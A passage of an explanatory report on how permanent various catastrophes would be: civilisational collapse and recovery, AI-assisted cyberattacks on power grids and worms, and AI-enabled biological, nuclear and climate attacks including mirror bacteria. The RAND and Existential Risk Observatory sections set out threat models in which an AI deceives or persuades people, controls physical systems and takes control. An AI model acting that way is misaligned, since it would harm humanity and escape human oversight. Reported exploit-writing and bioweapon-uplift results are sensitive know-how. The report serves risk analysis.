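If s is 10 per cent, the total cannot fall below 10 per cent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez recognises the problem but expects conditions to vary widely between regions. A nuclear winter, for instance, might end farming in the northern hemisphere but not everywhere in the southern.

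She estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. This judgement is based on limited research, since she reports spending only about an hour on some of the questions behind it. The broader conclusion has better support, because people lived in many climates for thousands of years without modern technology. ÓhÉigeartaigh also considers extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined.

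### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Survivors who can feed themselves might still never regain cities, industry and science. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) among works on what might lead survivors to recover or die out. Bostrom would expect even a completely collapsed civilisation to recover eventually, and asks anyone who predicts otherwise to explain what would prevent recovery.

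Rodriguez examined the possible obstacles in a draft from 2019 and 2020, which she later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She argues that people would probably reinvent farming in a suitable climate, because they invented it independently in several regions after the last ice age. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it began only once, in Britain, and then spread. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close, while others think Britain needed an unusual combination of coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention.

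People rebuilding after a collapse would have a great advantage over the first inventors because they could read about the solutions. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez estimates that 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books can last for centuries in dry air. Survivors who knew about germs, crop rotation and electric generators could skip much of the original trial and error.

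People learn many skills by working alongside someone who already has them, so these skills can disappear even while examples of the work survive. Builders largely lost the ability to make concrete structures after the fall of Rome and recovered it only in the 19th century, even though the Pantheon, with its concrete dome, remained standing. Islanders in part of Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were left stranded. Neither society had detailed manuals in thousands of libraries, as modern society does, so these examples may overstate the risk today. But manuals would be of little use to survivors who could not read them or make the tools they require.

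Bostrom suggested in 2002 that modern society may have used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society would need to rebuild. Rodriguez replies that a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Accessible coal therefore remains, but modern miners dig it with enormous machines and move it by rail. Survivors on other continents might have no comparable deposit. They could use charcoal, water power and wind instead, but growth would be slower.

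Depleted ores would hinder recovery less than depleted coal, because mining moves metal without destroying it. The steel and copper in ruined cities would often be easier to collect than fresh ore, at least until the steel rusted away. Burnt coal cannot be reused, so each further collapse would leave less fuel for the next recovery.

A damaged climate could be a more serious obstacle. The cooling after a nuclear war would probably last at most ten years, but Rodriguez expects warming from greenhouse gases to persist for hundreds of thousands of years. If the warming became extreme enough, farming might be much harder than it was for the first farmers. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because of this possibility. It is the strongest of these objections because the warming would affect every group of survivors at once,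 and the knowledge kept in libraries could not reverse it. But it applies only if the warming is extreme, since a moderately hotter world would probably still have large areas fit for crops.

Further disasters could strike while people were weak. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that a world recovering from nuclear war might lack the resources to divert an asteroid. Bostrom suggests that a discovery might let tiny groups bring down civilisation, and that it might be impossible to erase the knowledge. Each new civilisation might then fall when it reached the same point. He doubts that this cycle could continue indefinitely, because its cause would have to destroy civilisation every time without ever killing everyone, even though later societies could learn from earlier ones.

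### What past collapses can show

Societies have recovered from enormous losses. The Black Death killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europeans in the 14th century, and by some accounts it left survivors with up to twice as many resources per person. The plague left fields, buildings and most institutions in place, so Europe's recovery is good evidence that societies can recover from population loss, but weaker evidence that they can recover from war or a ruined climate.

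When Mycenaean Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, palaces burned, the population fell, and the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. They learned to write again by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people of the eastern Mediterranean. A society can therefore lose a basic skill for many generations and still regain it. But the Greeks had neighbours to learn from, and after a worldwide collapse there might be no intact societies left to help.

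Unlike today, most people in earlier societies farmed, so the fall of a government did not immediately threaten the food supply. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter observes in *The collapse of complex societies* that complex societies now cover the planet and depend on one another. One failure could therefore spread much further than it did in the Bronze Age.

Regional collapses are good evidence that people can survive and rebuild when some societies remain intact, but they don't establish how likely recovery would be after a global collapse. The historical record is also biased towards recovery, because if a worldwide collapse had never ended, there would be no historians to study it.

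### Published estimates

Most published figures cover extinction or existential catastrophe in general, and few cover recovery. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. The Stern Review (2006), a British government study of climate economics, assumed a small yearly chance of extinction when deciding how much weight to give the future. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled experts in 2008, and Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2024.

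| Source | What the figure covers | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Extinction from natural causes | Below 1 in 870,000 a year | Statistics from the survival record |
| Stern Review | Extinction | 0.1 per cent a year, or 9.5 per cent a century | Assumption |
| Bostrom (2002) | Existential catastrophe, with no date given | At least 25 per cent | Judgement alone |
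| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction before 2100 | 19 per cent (median) | Judgement alone, from an informal poll |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | About 1 in 6 | Judgement alone |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction from advanced AI, or something equally bad | At least 10 per cent, according to 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording | Judgement alone, from a survey |
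| Rodriguez | Recovery of technological civilisation after a collapse | 97 to 99.99 per cent | Calculation from judged inputs |

Only the natural-risk figure is based on observed survival, and it excludes nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. Even for natural threats it may be too low, because modern societies have weaknesses that earlier humans did not. Ord's figure is close to the 2008 poll's, but this is only weak evidence that either is right, because people in a small field read and influence one another. Ord claims only that his figure is the right order of magnitude.

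### A recovery that takes centuries

Rodriguez's figure for recovery depends heavily on one input, so it is less reassuring than it looks. She estimates that regaining today's technology would take between 100 and 33,000 years, and that the survivors would face a 1 in 870,000 risk of natural extinction each year. Over 33,000 years that adds up to a risk of nearly 4 per cent, close to what her lower figure implies. The calculation leaves out war, leftover weapons, a hostile climate and anything else that might stop the recovery for good.

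No one has measured the yearly chance of such a failure in a weakened world. The table shows how much it matters:

| Yearly chance of permanent failure | Recovery takes 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01 per cent fail | 0.1 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 per cent | 63 per cent | Nearly all |

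Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification. The risk would probably be highest in the first decades after a collapse, when groups of survivors were small, and might rise again once people rediscovered powerful weapons.

This uncertainty also makes a centuries-long recovery hard to classify. For the first ten generations it could look the same as an unrecoverable collapse, so nobody living through it could tell which had happened. Their lives might be improving even though another collapse was coming, or they might see no progress even though an industrial revolution was only a century away.

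People disagree just as sharply about value. Bostrom (2013) calls a delay of even several million years "brief" compared with the future humanity could have, so by that standard a recovery that took 500 years would lose almost nothing. An economist who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year would treat the same collapse as practically permanent. Bostrom (2002) also noted that if a good future has to include the people alive today, any delay that outlasts them is itself an existential catastrophe.

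In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Seth Baum and colleagues proposed comparing such cases by the whole path that civilisation might take, including any recovery, for as long as it could exist. On this view, a collapse followed by 500 years of rebuilding and a long future is very different from one that ends in extinction after 500 years, even if both initially kill the same number of people.

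People deciding today can't know whether a collapse would be followed by recovery, so it makes sense to count the chance of no recovery as part of the harm. If that chance is 9.5 per cent, someone who cares mainly about the long-term future should regard the collapse as about a tenth as bad as extinction, in addition to the deaths and the centuries of hardship.

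## Cyberattacks with AI: from lost data to broken equipment

No cyberattack has come close to ending a civilisation, and technicians can repair the harm from most of them within days or weeks. How long the harm lasts depends mostly on what the victims have to restore. A wiped computer is easier to restore than a wrecked turbine, because its owner can reinstall everything from another copy.

### What victims have to restore

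| What attackers do | What the victim loses | Way back | Usual time | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data | Secrecy | None, though new passwords can limit the damage | Never | Permanent |
| Delete or scramble data | Records and programs | Backups | Days to weeks, or never if no copy exists | Recoverable in most cases |
| Disable controllers | Remote control of equipment | New software or new devices | Hours for the supply, weeks or months for the devices | Recoverable |
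| Break heavy machines | Physical capacity | Repair or a factory order | Months to years | Multi-year, if spares run out |

Data theft is permanent because the owner can never be sure of getting every copy back. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken security-clearance files on millions of Americans, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Fingerprints can't be replaced the way stolen passwords can, but the country carried on much as before.

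Encryption may only postpone this kind of harm, since a thief who can't read a stolen file can keep it until somebody breaks the code. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare warned AI could threaten today's encryption standards. US security agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Stronger encryption protects files against later thefts, but it doesn't protect copies that thieves already hold.

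Victims can usually recover deleted data, sometimes by luck. In 2017, the malware NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, nearly wiped all the data of the Danish shipping company Maersk. One essential server survived in Ghana because a blackout had hit the area shortly before the attack, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Maersk's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. A firm with no surviving copy of its records would have lost them permanently.

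### Attacks on power grids

Hackers first caused a blackout on 23 December 2015, when they cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The attackers had also ruined some of the devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months. On 17 December 2016 another attack shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for a little over an hour.

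In both cases people could take over the computers' work by hand. A more automated grid with fewer field staff might take longer to recover, but recovery would still depend on getting people to the sites rather than waiting for a factory to make new equipment.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 damaged more devices but caused no power cuts. It hit at least 30 wind and solar farms during cold, snowy weather, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. The attackers damaged controllers at the farms' substations, so grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

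On the same day, the attackers tried to wipe the computers of a large heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. Security software detected and blocked the wiping program.

A second, smaller plant fared worse, though this became public only months later. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, describes an attack that shut down the plant's steam turbine and water treatment equipment. Operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and the plant's 50,000 heat customers noticed nothing. The attack was part of the first purely destructive cyber campaign against Poland's energy sector.

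The turbine stopped, but CERT Polska does not mention any damage to it. Whether equipment is damaged or only stopped determines how long the harm lasts. In Spain, machines that had only tripped were running again within a day. At two of the wind and solar farms, the attackers also disabled protective relays. CERT Polska reports no further harm from this, but on a grid without working relays, a single accident could cause damage that takes much longer to repair.

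### What computer worms cost

The most expensive cyberattacks have hit ordinary office computers. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm did about $1 billion of damage in May 2017 and that NotPetya did about $10 billion the following month.

The NotPetya figure is better supported than the WannaCry figure. It rests on work by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and found that firms further down the supply chain lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. Some of that revenue probably went to competitors, which would make the true loss smaller. But the sum leaves out Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti had to extrapolate the WannaCry figure from costs at English hospitals,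 and they have little confidence in it.

Both worms could have done far more. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a researcher triggered by accident after about seven hours, when it had infected some 230,000 computers. Until then the number had doubled roughly every 1.2 hours. If it had gone on doing so, the number infected after t more hours would have been

N = 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2)

Ten more hours would have brought it to about 75 million, and at a constant cost per computer the damage would have passed $300 billion. Halstead and Righetti doubt totals that large because a worm runs out of vulnerable computers, defenders disconnect their networks, and a company that has already stopped work loses little more when the rest of its machines fail. They estimate about $100 billion for a worst-case version in 2017. The insurance market Lloyd's had estimated a similar range, $85 billion to $193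 billion, for a hypothetical worm that spread by email.

Even in the worst case, the harm would be recoverable. In one of the study's calculations, a worm leaves 100 million computers fit only for scrap. Manufacturers ship roughly 250 million PCs a year, so they could replace all 100 million in about five months, though patients could die while hospital systems were down and some firms would never reopen.

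### What AI adds to the danger from worms

Both worms relied on code that the US National Security Agency had spent nearly a year writing and then lost in a leak. Halstead and Righetti call such code an "elite exploit", meaning it gives an attacker deep control over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. They argue that the difficulty of writing elite exploits is the main thing stopping less skilled hackers from launching major worms. If AI removed that difficulty, tens of thousands of people might be able to try, and many of them would show less restraint than a government.

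In a small survey, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters estimated the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Assuming that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit in three months, and that the developer had released the model's weights without safeguards, the median expert put the chance at 41 per cent and the median forecaster at 15 per cent. Each figure was at least three times the same group's estimate without the AI.

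The ratios are more reliable than the levels. When the survey asked for total yearly damage without any new AI, the answers were about ten times higher than the historical record implies, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible. Their own model suggests that such an AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm.

The survey also predates a large jump in AI models' ability to write exploits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti found no single published result that met all their criteria for an elite exploit, but they could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet the survey's condition.

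### The state of attacks in December 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people alone, partly because attackers can use cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

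The FBI followed on 5 December with a notice on "largely automated cyberattacks", *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI.) It warned that attackers had used AI since at least October against organisations around the world, including several kinds of critical infrastructure. The FBI describes AI helping at every stage from finding a target to copying its data, but does not describe any broken equipment. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, notes that the FBI had warned about a single hacking tool in November and now extended the warning to the whole class. Skinner reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" automated attacks, including some on infrastructure.

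Finding software flaws has so far outpaced exploiting them. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had just fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

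The flaws found in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, fit the same pattern. Its developers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, after researchers had found them in audits with AI models. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would exploit the flaws before websites installed the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is a short time to judge by, but website owners could at least install the fix immediately.

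The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December, urged all organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had just solved the hardest test network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had planted no flaw in it for them to find. A statement that AI attacks contained nothing novel in November may soon be out of date. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, an announcement from the same month, predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

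### When cyber harm would last for years

AI lets attackers launch more attacks, faster, and against many targets at the same time. It has not shortened the wait for heavy equipment, which averaged 128 weeks for large transformers in 2025, though better designs or robots might one day. Until then, a cyberattack would leave a country without electricity for years only if it broke many slow-to-replace machines at about the same time. Utilities could handle the loss of a few by using spares and rerouting power, and if the machines broke one by one over several years, factories could build replacements fast enough.

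Attackers might instead try to keep a grid down by hacking it repeatedly, as Russia does with missiles. AI agents are well suited to this because they cost little and can run continuously. But operators can defend against hacking, though not missiles, by disconnecting the computer network and working by hand, as the Ukrainian crews did in 2015. An attacker using only software would probably find each new attack harder. Even so, a few weeks of interruptions during a black start could do great harm.

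The number of attacks matters less than whether they succeed or fail together. Suppose a region can cope with losing 11 large machines, as in the transformer example, and attackers try to break one at each of 100 sites. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the attackers will most likely break one machine or none, and the chance of breaking 12 or more is below one in a billion. If all 100 sites instead use the same equipment with the same flaw, the attempts work everywhere or nowhere, and the region has a 1 per cent chance of losing all 100 machines.

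Real grids contain both uniform and varied equipment. Most of the Polish wind and solar farms used controllers from the same manufacturer, which helps explain how attackers damaged devices at so many sites in a day. Large transformers differ far more from one another, though the digital relays that protect them are standard products. This variety makes transformers slow to replace, but it may also make them harder to break all at once.

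### Whether software can break heavy machines

Software can break some machines. In a 2007 test at the Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator using only digital commands. The Stuxnet worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, ruined about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009. Germany's information security agency reported in 2014 that hackers had caused massive damage at a steelworks by preventing staff from shutting down a blast furnace properly.

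Each of these cases involved one site, far short of a national loss of equipment, and Iran replaced its centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large power transformer. A transformer has few moving parts, and an overload usually takes time to overheat it, so staff have a chance to disconnect it. Many sites also have mechanical safety devices that can't be controlled over a network.

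Researchers at the security company Dragos concluded that the 2016 attackers in Ukraine had tried to disable protective relays, hoping that equipment would be damaged when crews restored the power. The attempt failed, which suggests that some attackers want to cause physical damage but find it hard to do even after they have gained access.

Estimates collected by Halstead and Righetti put the whole Stuxnet operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including spies and copies of the centrifuges for testing the malware. The malware and its exploits cost perhaps $3 million to $20 million. So far, AI has mainly reduced the cost of writing code, which was at most a few per cent of Stuxnet's total. An attacker would still need to know how a particular plant behaves and would have few chances to practise. Halstead and Righetti say they study worms rather than attacks on infrastructure because they think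 infrastructure attacks require a much broader set of skills.

This barrier could also fall, because a capable model can read engineering manuals and might build simulations good enough to replace some of the physical testing. A commentary from RUSI, a London defence think-tank, suggests that once attackers and defenders have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still make a difference, including the sabotage of physical equipment through computers. If that is right, states with engineers and test sites, rather than small groups with an AI model, are the most likely source of multi-year cyber harm for now.

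Based on the evidence, a multi-year cyberattack is possible in principle but has never happened. The lack of precedent is less reassuring than it was a year ago, because test results from early 2026 already understate what AI models can do.

### Faster defence and faster repair

Defenders have the same tools, and some people expect them to benefit more than attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI could help strengthen systems, detect intruders and automate the response. Software companies can also use AI to find and remove flaws in a new product before anyone installs it, an advantage attackers don't have. Halstead and Righetti think defenders might begin to benefit from this after 6 to 12 months, as tested software replaces the old.

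In the short run, though, a fix is useless until people install it. Suppose 90 per cent of users install an update within 30 days, at a steady rate. The share still exposed after t days is

10^(−t/30)

An attacker who needs two weeks to build an exploit from the published fix then finds 34 per cent of users unprotected, compared with 93 per cent for one who needs a day. Anthropic reports that Mythos produced its first exploit for one set of Windows flaws 31 minutes after the fix came out. Faster discovery by defenders can increase the danger for some weeks, because every published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. The Record reports that the NCSC's technology chief has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

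Power companies are in a worse position than most organisations. They run control equipment for decades and often have to wait for a planned shutdown to update it. They also can't give AI as much freedom as attackers can, because a wrong decision could itself cause a blackout. According to Martin (2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that attackers can generally use AI more freely than defenders can, and that this will probably favour attackers for now. The FBI nevertheless recommends that organisations let software isolate affected systems automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards.

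Release policy could give defenders some time. Halstead and Righetti's survey compared unrestricted open release with giving trusted defenders a four-month head start and with keeping the model closed and safeguarded. The median respondent thought either alternative would lower the risk of a major worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some pointed out that an eventual open release would undo much of the benefit of a head start. Four months would also be very little time to update substations.

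AI can speed up the repair of data and software. It can help to rebuild servers, check backups and reload controllers, all of which people could already do within weeks or months. It can also help to decide where the remaining transformers should go, but it can't wind the coils for new ones. So AI shortens recovery most for harm that was already recoverable. Against harm that would last for years, it is useful almost entirely for stopping the attack before equipment breaks.

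### What permanent harm would require

If hackers destroyed many transformers, the world could still build more. The harm to the electricity supply would become permanent only if people everywhere lost the factories, the materials or the knowledge, and survivors couldn't regain them. Software can't erase printed manuals or what engineers remember, and it can't reach machines that aren't connected to a network. Permanent loss would most likely come indirectly, from a blackout so long and widespread that hunger and disease destroyed the societies that could have repaired the grid. That would require a failure on several continents at once.

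A data theft could matter more in the long run than a blackout. If hackers copied the weights of a dangerous closed model and published them, its developer could not recall them, just as if it had released the model itself. Stolen research on pathogens could not be recalled after publication either. Any permanent harm to humanity would then come from what somebody did with the stolen files, which need not involve a computer network.

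## AI-enabled biological, nuclear and climate attacks

A released virus can keep copying itself, and some gases warm the planet for centuries after a factory emits them, whereas a transformer wrecked by hackers does no further damage. Whether an attack could do permanent harm depends largely on whether its effects spread or persist without further effort from the attacker, whether any people are out of its reach, and whether the survivors could rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise lists the preservation of recovery capacity among the factors that determine how severe an AI catastrophe would be.

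### RAND's test of extinction

The American research institute RAND examined all three kinds of attack in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so numerous, adaptable and dispersed. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

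In the nuclear scenario, humanity would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

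RAND was less sure about pathogens. Its researchers could not determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction, but they did not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 820,000 survivors (0.01 per cent of 8.2 billion), as in Rodriguez's example of a collapse. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The figure of 820,000 assumes that everyone catches the disease. If 1 per cent of people avoided infection, about 83 million would survive, roughly a hundred times as many. RAND thought that lethality close to 100 per cent was probably achievable, so an attacker's main obstacle would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.

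The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole earth uninhabitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear what AI would add.

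RAND concluded that an AI could cause extinction in any of these scenarios only if it aimed at extinction, controlled the physical systems involved, persuaded or deceived people for long enough, and kept running after its human maintainers had died. It also concluded that extinction was not plausible unless somebody or something intended it.

Sceptics rely heavily on the last of the four. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, records the argument that powerful AI will still depend on human infrastructure, so a collapse would shut it down while some people were still alive. Robots could weaken this argument, and another RAND paper warns that millions of them may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". But robots that can attack people can't necessarily run power stations and chip factories for years.

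### Whether the test was too narrow

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on AI risk, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND chose. It also argued that researchers cannot reliably measure risk by predicting the plans of something much smarter than themselves.

The group's main objection is that an AI would not need to kill everyone, or even most people, to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any period. The group also doubts that an AI would need capable robots, since it could hire or deceive people to do the physical work.

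RAND could reply that it chose a narrow question on purpose. A commenter on the post made this point and added that losing control would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The study also lists the ability to persuade people among its four requirements, so it does not ignore human helpers.

The study puts no upper limit on the total risk from AI, and Vermeer's summary that extinction would be "very hard" to bring about covers only the methods his team examined. The narrow test is still useful for judging permanence because it separates an attack's physical effects from who is in charge afterwards. The Dutch example also illustrates recovery, since Allied armies freed the Netherlands within five years. An AI whose aims conflicted with people's would have to prevent any such reversal to stay in control.

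### Why most pandemics end

A contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker, but an epidemic normally runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model, each early case infects R₀ others and everyone who recovers stays immune. The share of people who never catch the disease, s, then satisfies

s = e^(−R₀(1 − s))

If R₀ is 3, about 6 per cent of people escape infection even if nobody takes precautions. In practice, people do take precautions and governments close borders.

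The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 per cent of the world's population, and COVID-19 killed many millions a century later. Survivors of both pandemics still had their farms, factories and institutions. A virus can also persist for centuries without permanently harming society, as measles did before there was a vaccine.

A deliberate attack could be much worse, because an attacker might release a disease in many places at once and keep releasing it. The disease might kill so many essential workers that food and power supplies failed. The harm would be permanent only if the disease reached nearly every isolated group, or left survivors too few or too scattered to rebuild. People on remote islands or at polar stations could stay away from others until the outbreak ended, but they would be much less safe from a pathogen that did not need human hosts.

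### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody has yet made one, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes mirror life as "strictly hypothetical".

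In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Some of them had previously worked towards mirror life themselves. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so the researchers argued that bacteria with reversed molecules might escape notice and multiply in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check also depend on molecular shape, and they might not attack mirror bacteria. The bacteria could then settle in soil and water and go on infecting people from there.

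An epidemic of mirror bacteria would not end for the usual reasons. Avoiding other people would not protect anyone who could catch the infection from the ground, and the bacteria would not need human hosts to survive. If they also killed crops, people in shelters would eventually run out of food. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) notes that existing drugs might not work either, because they are built for molecules of the opposite handedness.

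Much of the dispute concerns whether the bacteria could hold their own outside a laboratory. Their population after t days would be roughly

N = N₀e^(gt)

where N₀ is the number released and g is the daily rate of growth minus the daily rate of death. A population that grows by 1 per cent a day is 38 times larger after a year, while one that shrinks by 1 per cent a day has fallen to less than 3 per cent of its original size. So a small difference in fitness decides whether a release dies out or spreads until something else limits it, and nobody has measured g.

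Mirror bacteria might not spread in the wild, because they could not digest many natural nutrients and the ones they could use are fairly scarce. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports the counterargument that they might spread anyway if nothing ate them.

The US National Academies brought specialists together in September 2025 to discuss mirror organisms. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record wide disagreement about how the immune system would respond to these organisms and whether they would survive in the wild. Some participants pointed out that nature contains some reversed amino acids and sugars, and that natural barriers might stop anyone from making a living mirror cell. Others wanted a research programme to narrow the disagreement. The participants spoke for themselves, so the proceedings are better evidence of how unsettled the science is than of which side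 is right.

If the warning is correct, mirror bacteria are also an exception to RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be intended. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who co-wrote the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an accidental escape could be "devastating for the entire world".

### What safeguards would change

Safeguards against mirror bacteria would do the most good before anyone creates them. According to The Biologist, those who warned about these bacteria do not believe anyone is now trying to make them, so a ban would interrupt little current work. Mirror molecules that cannot reproduce are a separate matter, because researchers hope to use them in longer-lasting medicines.

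The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger government action. A UNESCO ethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells, and two American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias, an environmental news site. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders' groups restrict money for high-risk mirror research more generally. One participant in the National Academies workshop suggested drawing a red line well before a living mirror cell, at the mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins.

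None of these voluntary measures would bind a determined attacker. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found in July that governments had still not set out any policy on mirror life.

Safeguards could do much less after a release. Nield reports that in 2026 researchers at Strathclyde and Durham universities proposed detecting the bacteria by how light twists as it leaves a sample, but they have not yet tested the method. Early detection might let a government sterilise a laboratory or a small site. Once the bacteria were established across a continent, detection would mainly help people avoid contaminated places.

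### How much AI helps with biology

AI could let more people attempt a biological, nuclear or climate attack, or help experts do something new. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that a system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 contradicts sceptics' claim that language models add little to ordinary sources, but gives some support to their claim that the models cannot supply practical skill.

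AI models do very well on written tasks. Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) tested virologists on practical laboratory problems in their own specialities. With internet access, the virologists answered 22 per cent of their questions correctly on average, while OpenAI's o3 answered 44 per cent of the whole test correctly. In a trial the same year, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet. The groups were small, and someone with a good written plan would still have much to do to produce a working weapon.

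In a 2026 study, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing many hours for some problems. The novices who used language models were about four times as accurate as those who did not, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet.

Language models have shown much weaker effects in practical laboratory work. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone for up to eight weeks of harmless laboratory tasks that resemble work with viruses. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

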